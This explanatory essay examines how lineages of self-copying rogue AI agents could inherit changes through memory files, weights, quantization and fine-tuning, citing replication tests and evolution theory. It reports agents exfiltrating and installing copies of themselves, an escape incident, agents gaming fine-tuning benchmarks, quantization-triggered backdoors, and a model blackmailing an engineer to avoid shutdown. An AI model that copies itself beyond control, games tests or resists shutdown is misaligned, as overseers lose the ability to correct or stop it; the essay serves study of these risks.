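# How changes could be inherited in lineages of self-copying rogue AI agents

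## What a copied agent consists of and what inheritance requires

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions such as running commands on a computer, browsing websites, sending messages and spending money. A rogue agent is one that runs outside the control of its developer or owner. Since nearly everything in an agent is software, a rogue agent with access to a second computer could install a working copy of itself there, and the copy could do the same.

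Copying alone only raises the number of agents. For a population to evolve, the copies would have to differ and pass their differences on. How well a difference is passed on depends on which part of the agent it is in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want safety audits to include the question "Can this system become a lineage?" They list prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies among the things that might persist from one generation to the next. Nearly all the evidence on how well these persist comes from systems that people built and ran in laboratories, so applying it to rogue agents requires a further inference, which is sometimes doubtful.

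### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is its model, which consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to a text. The weights are stored in one or more large files. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, changes these numbers and produces new files of about the same total size. People can make many fine-tuned versions from the same starting model, called the base model. An adapter is a small, separate set of weights that a user adds to a base model to change its behavior without changing the original files. It achieves a similar result to fine-tuning with fewer resources.

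A model outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text. A small program picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The sampling settings, a few numbers in a configuration file, control how the program picks. The best known is temperature. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely fragment, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. These settings matter for inheritance because random picks let two agents with identical files behave differently.

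The scaffold is the prompts, tools and program code around the model that make it an agent. A prompt is text that the model receives at the start of a session, usually instructions and a goal. The code passes text to the model, runs any command in the reply, adds the result to the text and passes everything back, repeating these steps in a loop. In most agents the weights stay fixed throughout and the text of a session disappears when the session ends, so the agent has to write down anything it will need later. It keeps these notes in memory files. Some agents also keep a skill library, which is a collection of reusable procedures or programs. The scaffold, memory files and skill library are all ordinary text and code, so any computer can copy them exactly.

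An agent can copy its files, but not its money, accounts or rented servers. If it gives a thousand copies the password to an account, they all share one balance, and money that one copy spends is no longer available to the others. A parent can give its copies resources of their own only by dividing what it has or by earning more.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) defines copying as the transfer of prompts, weights and harness (a common word for the scaffold's code). The new machine also needs a program that loads the weights and runs the model, which the agents in the paper's tests installed themselves. Some of those agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from the parent. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman,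 2026) describes an AI worm that either carries its weights along or downloads them again from a public hub. A copy that downloads the public weights does not inherit any changes its parent made to its own weights.

### Agents that cannot reach their own weights

An agent can copy its weights only if they are on a machine it can read, and for many of the strongest models they are not. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep those weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets an outside program send text and receive the model's reply. Such an agent's scaffold and memory files can be on any rented computer, but its only access to the model is a key, a string of characters that identifies a paying account. The agent can copy the scaffold, memory files and key to another machine, and the copy will run, but the weights stay on the company's servers.

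Air and colleagues had to work around this limit when they tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which they could use only through an API. They gave the agents the weights of an openly available model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to install on the target machine. The new agent on that machine ran on Qwen, so it inherited nothing from the weights of Claude or GPT.

A lineage that depends on someone else's API is also fragile in a way that has no good parallel in biology. The company can close the account and stop every copy that uses it. It can also replace the model with a newer version, which changes all the copies at once without any of them inheriting the change. An agent could escape this dependence by stealing the weight file, but that is a separate ability. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues treat it separately in their test suite RepliBench, which divides autonomous replication into obtaining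 resources, exfiltrating model weights, replicating onto computing hardware and persisting there for long periods.

### One agent and its two copies

Suppose a rogue agent, A, runs an openly available model on a rented server and earns money from small programming jobs. Its memory file contains about forty lines of notes, including a rule to spend 10 percent of its income on renting more servers. A rents two more machines. On the first, it installs an exact copy of all its files and starts agent B. On the second, it installs the same files but changes the 10 in the memory file to 30 before starting agent C. B and C have the same weights, scaffold and sampling settings, and differ only by one digit in the memory file.

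A, B, C and all their later copies form a lineage, which is an agent together with its copies, their copies and so on. C is a variant, meaning a member of a lineage that differs from its parent in something it can pass on. If C's server had a slow processor, C would also run more slowly than A. That slowness would not make C a variant, because a copy of C on a faster machine would not be slow.

The change reached C through its memory file, the channel in this case. A channel is a part of the agent, or a process, through which a change can reach a copy or another lineage. A could instead have put the 30 percent rule into the prompt, or fine-tuned the weights until the model spent 30 percent without any instruction. An observer who saw only C's spending might not be able to tell which channel A had used. But the three changes would take very different amounts of resources to make, and a later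 copy could erase a line of text far more easily than a habit trained into the weights.

### The conditions for natural selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, names three principles:

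- Variation: individuals differ in form, physiology or behavior.
- Differential reproduction: individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

The invented lineage can meet all three. Suppose it starts with only B and C, and that agents with the 10 percent rule double in number every six months while agents with the 30 percent rule double every two months. After a year there are 4 agents of B's kind and 64 of C's, so the share of agents with the 30 percent rule has risen from half to 94 percent. If every new copy instead started with a fresh memory file and the original 10 percent rule, C would still make more copies than B, but those copies would reproduce no faster than B's, and the 30 percent rule would not spread beyond C.

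Lewontin noted that his principles leave the mechanism of inheritance open. A population will evolve whether parents and offspring resemble each other because of genes on the chromosomes, other material in the cell or culture, so by this reasoning a text file could also carry inheritance. He also noted that individuals need not compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster, and so would agents with plenty of cheap servers if some copied themselves faster.

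Very simple things can satisfy the conditions. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a molecule related to DNA, into a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, and some of these took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so in 41 minutes the original doubled ten times and the mutant twenty. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage. Selection occurred even though people set up the system and supplied everything in it, as they do with today's self-copying models.

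However, unequal numbers of offspring do not prove selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that selection also requires the variation to have caused the difference in reproduction. If a power failure destroys B's server, the 30 percent rule becomes more common, but the rule did not cause the increase. Biologists call such accidental change drift. In a lineage of five or ten agents, luck could easily outweigh the effect of any rule in a memory file.

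The unit that reproduces can also be smaller than the whole organism. Lewontin reports that in a mutant of the fungus *Neurospora*, abnormal mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) crowd out the normal ones inside the cell. In a mutant of another fungus, *Aspergillus*, a variant particle spreads within cells even though a fungus that carries only that variant dies. An agent also consists of parts that can spread separately. A passage of text that agents tend to copy into one another's memory files could become common even if it slowed the reproduction of every agent that carried it.

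### Genotype, phenotype and heritability

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the hereditary information it carries, from its phenotype, its observable form and behavior. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of the genotype is the set of files it can pass on, and the phenotype is what it does. Random sampling makes agents with identical files act differently, and an edit to a file may have no effect on behavior, for instance because the model ignores the edited line. Copy fidelity, the degree to which a copy matches its parent, can therefore refer to either files or behavior. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm within minutes that the files match, but confirming that the behavior matches takes repeated tests.

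Heritability measures how well differences between parents predict differences between their offspring. *High Heritability Is Compatible with the Broad Distribution*, a study of HIV, defines it as the genotypic variance divided by the phenotypic variance, or the share of the observed differences that comes from inherited ones. To estimate it, researchers plot each offspring's trait against its parent's and take the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Suppose an observer records the share of income that four parent agents, and one copy of each, spend on new servers:

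| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Copy (%) | 18 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 25 |

The slope is the covariance of parent and copy divided by the variance of the parents. Multiplying the parent's distance from 25 by the copy's distance from 25 for each pair, and adding the results, gives 105 + 25 + 5 + 165 = 300. The parents' squared distances from 25 add up to 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500. The slope is 300/500, or 0.6. Two parents that differ by 10 points will on average have copies that differ by 6.

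The slope also indicates how far selection can move the population. If only the parents at 30 and 40 percent reproduce, they average 35, 10 points above the whole population. Their copies average 31, a gain of 6 points. With a slope of 1, the copies would have kept the full 10 points, and with a slope of 0, they would have averaged 25. In agents, chance alone could lower the slope below 1 even when every file copies perfectly. A parent that spent 40 percent in one month may have done so partly because of a run of unusual samples, which its copies would not inherit.

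If the parents are all identical, the variance in the denominator is zero and the slope is undefined. So when an agent copies itself flawlessly, copy fidelity is high, but heritability can't be measured and selection can't act until some variation appears.

HIV is a closer model for agents than most animals are, because each infection, like a copied agent, usually has a single parent. The study of HIV compares the person who transmitted the virus with the person who caught it, as parent and offspring. *Heritability of plumage colour morph variation in a wild population*, on Australian magpies, notes that in a species with two parents, a regression on one parent measures only half the heritability. A similar correction would apply to an agent whose model came from merging, which combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic.

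The slope can also come out too high. *Immuno-epidemiological Modeling of HIV-1 Predicts High Heritability of the Set-Point Virus Load* notes that the slope estimates the genetic share correctly only if what passes to the recipient does not depend on the transmitter's environment. Agents would often violate this condition. For example, a parent in a region with expensive servers might write notes about saving money and pass them to its copies, which would then spend little wherever they ran. A geneticist would say this inflates the estimate, but the resemblance still counts for selection in Lewontin's sense, provided that it persists in later generations.

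### Vertical, horizontal and Lamarckian inheritance

A bacterium duplicates its chromosome before it divides, and each daughter cell receives a full copy. *One health perspectives on pharmaceutical and clinical effluents driving multidrug resistance* calls this vertical gene transfer. If the parent cell carries a gene for antibiotic resistance, both daughters have it too. C's 30 percent rule also passes vertically, from C to its copies.

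Bacteria also acquire genes from cells that are not their parents. Burmeister (2015), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer*, lists the three well-understood ways this happens: a bacterium takes up loose DNA from its surroundings (transformation), receives genes directly from another cell (conjugation), or receives them from a virus that moves between cells (transduction). A previously sensitive strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* acquired resistance genes this way and became the methicillin-resistant strain CC398, which then continued to multiply and evolve in the ordinary way.

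An agent from an unrelated lineage might find C's notes on a shared server and adopt the 30 percent rule, which is horizontal transfer through text. Model merging could similarly transfer traits held in the model itself, as could distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs. Horizontal transfer makes a trait's spread less dependent on the lineage it arose in. C could disappear without leaving any copies while its rule spread through the descendants of agents that had read its notes.

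Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, is the passing on of changes that an individual acquired during its lifetime. The usual example is a blacksmith whose children are born with strong arms because he built up his own. Animals do not generally inherit such changes, because exercise alters muscles but not the DNA in eggs and sperm. An agent with a memory file can pass on what it learns by copying the file. If C finds after three months that a certain client never pays and writes this down, every copy it makes from then on starts with the warning.

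An agent's experience leaves no trace in its weights if they stay fixed while it works. A change in the weights is Lamarckian only if the agent trains its model on that experience, which is possible in principle. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run and can combine this with updates to the model. Lamarckian inheritance could make a lineage change much faster than blind copying errors would, because an agent can write down what worked. It can also write down a mistaken conclusion, which its copies will inherit.

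### Whether a rogue lineage exists

In tests by Air and colleagues, agents copied themselves across deliberately vulnerable machines, and their copies made further copies. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified trials, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Outside such tests, it emerged in July 2026 that an attack on Hugging Face had involved no human; The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) attributes it to two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. By September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents had left the closed environments meant to hold them, though it rejected the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism.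 A breakout is still well short of a lineage that finds its own computers and keeps reproducing. As of October 2026, there was no known case of a self-sustaining rogue lineage, and Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, dated October 9, classed full escape as hypothetical but "perhaps nearby". In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call evolving AI a grave and possibly imminent threat, but accept that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Boudry thinks they overstate how soon it will be.

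## Copying the weight file

An agent that runs an openly available model can copy its weights like any other file, and the copy is normally identical to the original, bit for bit. Disks and networks occasionally change a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, but computers catch nearly all such errors. Disks and server memory store extra bits computed from the data, which the hardware uses to find and correct a changed bit. Network software attaches a checksum to each packet, and if the checksum doesn't match on arrival, the receiver discards the packet and the sender resends it. Encrypted connections add a much stronger check. The agent can also compute a checksum of the whole file on both machines and compare the results. With SHA-256, a common method, the checksum is 64 characters long, and changing one bit of the file changes nearly all of them.

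If a wrong bit got through anyway, its effect would depend on its position. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and seven for its digits. For a weight of 0.02, flipping the last digit bit changes the value by less than 1 percent. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 7 followed by 36 zeros, which would probably reduce the model's output to nonsense. The other fourteen flips all leave the weight between -0.02 and 0.32, and one such change among billions of weights would rarely have a noticeable effect. Random copying errors would therefore usually either do nothing or break the model, providing little useful variation for selection to act on.

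In tests by Air and colleagues, agents that reached the copying stage but then failed usually did so because the transfer timed out or they ran out of room for text. A model will not normally load from an incomplete file, so a failed transfer leaves no working copy.

### File size and transfer time

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, and about 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 72 minutes at the larger size and 18 minutes at the smaller.

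Making a copy therefore takes little time. Air and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes per replication, including setup. In one run, a 27-billion-weight model copied itself to three rented machines in turn, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes. Keeping the copying secret may be harder. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would create suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues reply in effect that large model transfers are routine in places that work with AI. Both can be right, since a transfer that stands out in an ordinary office might not stand out in a data center.

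### Exact copies supply no variation

Exact copying produces more agents but no inherited differences for selection to act on. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 replies from each of two small models, using the same weights and no random sampling, and every reply matched the original exactly. Random sampling, or processors that round numbers differently, can still make identical agents act differently, but these differences aren't stored in any file, so copying cannot pass them on.

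The weights change if someone fine-tunes them or mutates them at random. Even without that, a copy can differ from its parent because of how the agent makes or starts it.

### Quantization

A graphics card with 24 GB of memory cannot hold a 54 GB model, but it can hold a 4-bit version. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization. In the format that Kaya mainly studied, a program divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to one of sixteen values spaced evenly across its group's range. If the weights in a group run from -0.030 to 0.045, the values are 0.005 apart, and a weight of 0.0123 becomes 0.010. The file also records each group's range, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight. A 4-bit file of the 27-billion-weight model would therefore be about 15 GB.

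A copy with rounded weights passes them on unchanged to its own copies. No program can recover the lost digits, so a descendant on a larger machine still has rounded weights unless it obtains the original file again. The largest model that Air and colleagues tested had 122 billion weights in about 119 GB, or roughly 8 bits per weight. It had evidently already been compressed somewhat, and its direct copies inherited that compression.

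However, quantization produces only a few variants. This kind of rounding is not random, so ten agents that quantize the same parent with the same program and settings will produce ten identical files. A lineage could contain about as many versions as there are formats in use.

It is harder to say how much the rounding changes behavior. According to Kaya, a 4-bit model is nearly as capable as the original, and people usually check only capability. Kaya tested whether three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights still refused the same harmful requests after rounding. At 8 bits, most replies differed from the original somewhere in their wording, and the verdict on whether the model had complied changed for 3 to 10 percent of requests. Those verdicts changed in both directions, and the overall compliance rate stayed about the same.

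At 4 bits, two of the three models shifted, in opposite directions:

- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) at 16 bits, and with 34.8 percent at 4 bits. It had not become better at recognizing harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.
- Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant, but only when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. Its rate of harmful continuations then rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent, as judged by another model. Human labels gave a larger but much less certain increase.

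Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would cause the same shift. When Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise, the models' behavior shifted by up to several percentage points in either direction, with an average close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the estimated shift, and making the errors larger or smaller changed behavior roughly in proportion. The shift therefore came from the particular pattern of errors, which every later copy of the file would contain.

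Benchmark-like measures did not predict the shifts. The MXFP4 format reduced capability the most in all three models but barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations. Another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither Llama-3.2-3B nor Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya also cites an audit in which some formats changed refusal by up to 57 points, while no Q4_K_M version changed it by more than 3.

These measurements show that quantization can cause inherited changes in behavior, at least in small models. But they cover only refusals, and a change in refusals doesn't necessarily affect how fast an agent reproduces. It could do so indirectly, by changing whether the agent refuses to copy itself.

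A parent can also carry a trait that appears only in its quantized copies. Kaya cites Egashira and colleagues, who showed that someone can build a model that is harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantized.

### Sampling settings and prompt format

Two agents can have identical weight files and still run them differently. One might use a higher temperature or a different chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the model's instructions from a user's message. If the template is wrong, the text is arranged differently from the model's training data, and the model may answer badly. Some templates, such as Llama's, insert a date that changes from day to day. Kaya had to hold this date fixed to make runs comparable.

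An operator can also save memory without changing the weight file by compressing the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for the text it is working on. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-weight Qwen model refused 214 harmful requests with a 16-bit cache. It stopped refusing 1 of these with an 8-bit cache, 3 with a 4-bit cache, and 31 with a 3-bit cache. A copy on a machine with little memory could therefore behave noticeably differently from its parent even if the checksums of their weight files matched.

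Whether the next generation inherits a setting such as the temperature or cache precision depends on where it is stored. If it is in a startup script and the agent copies the script, the new agent will start with the same value. But in the tests by Air and colleagues, each parent worked out the installation for itself, so the new agents ended up with different startup scripts and configuration formats. A setting that the parent chooses anew for each copy would depend on the new machine's hardware or the parent's habits, and could disappear after one generation.

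### Fresh downloads and substitute models

If an agent's copy runs on a fresh download of the public weights, the copy and its descendants lose the parent's changes to the weights, unless one of them makes the changes again or gets them from elsewhere. Suppose a parent has fine-tuned its weights, one in five later copies uses a fresh download, and every agent makes the same number of copies. After five generations, about a third of the newest agents (0.8 to the fifth power) will still have the change. A fresh download can also undo quantization if the new machine has room for the full file.

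In the tests by Air and colleagues, agents downloaded the weights instead of copying them directly in only a minority of the successful runs. Nobody had suggested downloading, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often. Opus was installing Qwen's public weights anyway, so it lost nothing by downloading them. An agent that knew it had altered its own weights and wanted to keep the change would have a reason to copy them directly.

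The parent may also install a different model, because its own weights are on a company's servers or the new machine is too small. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried Google's Gemma 3 on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory. The version with 1 billion weights, quantized to a 768-megabyte file, ran comfortably. The version with 4 billion needed about 3.6 GB, but only 3 GB was free. The smaller model followed most of its instructions but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices.

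If an agent gives its copy a different model's weight file, all the weights change at once. If the new model copies itself, later generations inherit its weights as faithfully as they would have inherited the original ones. The original model can then influence the lineage only through the prompts, code and notes it handed over.

### What the replication tests copied

Researchers designed the replication tests to find out whether agents can make working copies, so the tests provide only indirect evidence about inheritance. RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, tests the component skills separately. AISI's *RepliBench*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one task that checks whether a deployed copy can deploy a further copy. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole process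 on 32 systems built on open models, with direct access to the target machine. The tests differ in which model the new agent ran on:

| Test | Model that directed the copying | Model installed for the copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models of early 2025 | A set of weights used in the task | Best model had over a 50% chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of 20 task families |
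| Pan and colleagues | 32 open models | The same model | 11 of 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials |
| Air and colleagues, open models | Four Qwen models | The same model | 0 to 33% of runs, excluding refusals |
| Air and colleagues, closed models | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% and 33% of runs, excluding refusals |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 | A model that fits on a small device | All eight machines in four of five trials |

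Pan and colleagues criticized earlier tests in which systems installed a different model instead of copying their own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked their systems to install Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the evaluator METR had used the even older GPT-J. Such a model might be unable to copy itself again, so Pan and colleagues required the copy to have the same functionality as its parent. In practice, they counted a trial as a success if the new model and agent were running and answered a greeting. This test showed that the copy worked but did not measure how closely its behavior matched the parent's.

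The best evidence on later generations comes from Air and colleagues, who let copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B make further copies. Excluding refusals, the success rate fell from 19 percent in the first generation to 9 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. The weights did not deteriorate, but each generation faced a different target. Refusals varied even more, from 62 percent of runs to none and then to 78 percent. Differences in the tasks and prompts probably explain most of this variation. Estimating heritability would require giving parents and copies the same tasks, because otherwise such effects would outweigh the inherited ones.

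The test by Zhou and Freeman provides the least evidence about inherited weights. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the directing model ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it. The models on the devices must have been smaller, so GLM-5.2 did not pass on its own weights. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected more broadly that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports a result from the same study that is more relevant to inheritance. The first generation of small models managed the setup task 45 percent of the time. Later generations, which inherited useful information through their predecessors' notes rather than through weights, managed it as much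 as 84 percent of the time.

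## Fine-tuning as a source of inherited change

Fine-tuning can give a lineage a practically unlimited number of different weight files, whereas quantization and fresh downloads can give it only a handful. An agent can also use fine-tuning to target a particular trait.

### How training changes the file

Suppose agent A wants C to spend 30 percent of its income on servers without any note telling it to. A writes a few hundred examples, each with a situation (C earned $400 this month) and the reply A wants (spend $120 on servers). A training program then repeats four steps:

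1. It runs the model on some examples and records the probability that the model gives to each fragment of the wanted reply.
2. It computes the loss, a number that is high when those probabilities are low. The usual loss for a fragment is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 5 percent gives a loss of 3.0 and one of 90 percent gives 0.1.
3. It computes the gradient, which states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
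4. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest method, the new weight is the old weight minus the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.01998.

After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the program saves the weights as a new file. The habit consists of slight shifts in very many weights, and the number 30 doesn't appear anywhere in the file. Every later copy of the file contains the same shifts. To get rid of the habit, a descendant would need further training or the original file.

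Chance also affects the result. Training programs usually shuffle the examples, so two agents that train the same model on the same examples will normally end up with different files.

### What an agent would need

To pass on changes through fine-tuning, an agent must be able to read and change its model's weights, which rules out agents that reach their model only through an API. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but the fine-tuned weights stay on their servers.

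Training also takes much more memory than running the model. A common method uses 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, eight for running averages of past gradients, and four for a more precise copy of the weight. The precise copy is needed because the training steps are so small. Near 0.02, the 16-bit format described earlier can only store values about 0.0001 apart, so rounding would erase a step of 0.00002. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights needs 432 GB for training, compared with 54 GB for running. That is more than the combined memory of five Nvidia H100s, which are data-center processors with 80 GB each. An agent that barely fits on its machine therefore can't retrain all its weights there, though training a low-rank adapter takes far less memory.

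Renting the hardware is fairly cheap. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) put the price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so a server with eight of them would cost $200 to $240 for ten hours.

Finally, the agent needs training examples and a way to judge the result. A could check within minutes whether the new model spends $120 out of $400. Finding out whether this makes the lineage grow faster would take months and many copies, so A would probably have to use a quicker measure. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, warns that unreliable feedback can steer such changes away from their purpose and that errors can accumulate over successive rounds.

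### How well agents fine-tune models

Rank and colleagues gave AI agents a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one H100 processor, internet access and ten hours. Each agent had to raise the model's score on one of seven tests, ranging from school mathematics to health advice. It had to find its own data and write its own training code. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on 203,178 programming examples, ran out of time, cut the set to 20,000 and later trained on 30,000. The model's score on a coding test rose from 0 to 37.3 percent. The run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in API fees, plus less than $30 for the processor.

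The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent. The untrained models scored 7.5 percent, and their makers' fine-tuned versions scored 51.1 percent. However, the untrained models reached 18.1 percent when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67 percent.

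Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives scores for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.5 |
| Trained by Kimi K3 | 30.3 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 |
| Official version | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79 percent of the gap between the untrained and official versions. The best agent in March closed 36 percent, though that figure is an average over all four base models. Kimi K3's score may matter more for rogue agents, because its maker, Moonshot, publishes the weights of many of its models.

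Some researchers have tried to improve the agents' scaffolds, for example with better ways to search for data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead proposes generating many practice tasks and training the agents' own models on them. A lineage whose weights had been trained this way would pass on its skill at fine-tuning along with everything else in the weights file.

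These results come from agents that trained models much smaller than the ones they ran on, which is easier than retraining themselves. The outcomes also varied widely, with GPT-5.2 averaging 52.5 percent over three attempts at the function-calling test, with a standard deviation of 40.8. An agent that fine-tuned its copies this unreliably would produce plenty of variants for selection to act on, but many would be poor. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting the maker's finished model as their own work. A rogue agent that used test scores to choose which version to copy could end up spreading a model that was good only at the test.

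Agents can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of misconduct in other models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one H200 GPU (a newer version of the H100) and tried again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Presumably an agent could use the same procedure to increase misconduct by aiming for a different score.

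### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model learns to write its own training examples. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it, called a self-edit. A program fine-tunes the model on this list and then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the passage. In the outer loop, the program repeats this with five self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

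Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on a passage alone barely helped (33.5 percent). Adding self-edits it wrote before any practice raised the score to 39.7 percent, and adding those it wrote after two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0 percent. With training data written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, the score was 46.3 percent. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, and practice raised the share of its choices that led to a correct answer from 20 to 72.5 percent. That test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with the right training settings.

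A rogue agent could use a similar method to move its notes into its weights. If C learned that a certain client never pays, wrote twenty statements that follow from this and fine-tuned on them, its copies could retain this fact even if they lost the memory file. This would be Lamarckian inheritance through the weights. The outer loop adds another heritable trait, skill at writing effective training data.

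People supplied the questions and correct answers that SEAL needed for each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage, which would remove this dependence on people if the questions were good enough. Evaluating one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so evaluating the 500 self-edits in the two rounds one after another would take four to six hours. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold, whereas SEAL's model chooses only training data and settings.

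### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Training a model to do one thing can change how it behaves in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known case, an experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a range of questions that did not ask for code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

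The paper reproduced the result and found the same effect after training on bad advice. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

Fine-tuning on bad advice in one area does not always cause broad misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models, made by training Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B separately on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, and bad medical advice. Half of each training set was ordinary conversation. On ten questions from Betley and colleagues, the Qwen model trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers 18 percent of the time, plus or minus 8 points. The other five hardly ever did. The paper concludes that the ordinary conversation suppressed the effect, since earlier work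 had found broad misalignment with the same kinds of bad advice. The base model evidently matters too, because Gemma was almost unaffected by the same financial examples.

Even within one model, some questions bring out far more misalignment than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted these differences from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training. They also tried different training schedules, but found no convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

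### When training changes conduct only narrowly

Anthropic has often had the opposite problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where, for instance, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, the fragments that a model reads and writes, and the average rate of misbehavior in three tests:

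| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1 |
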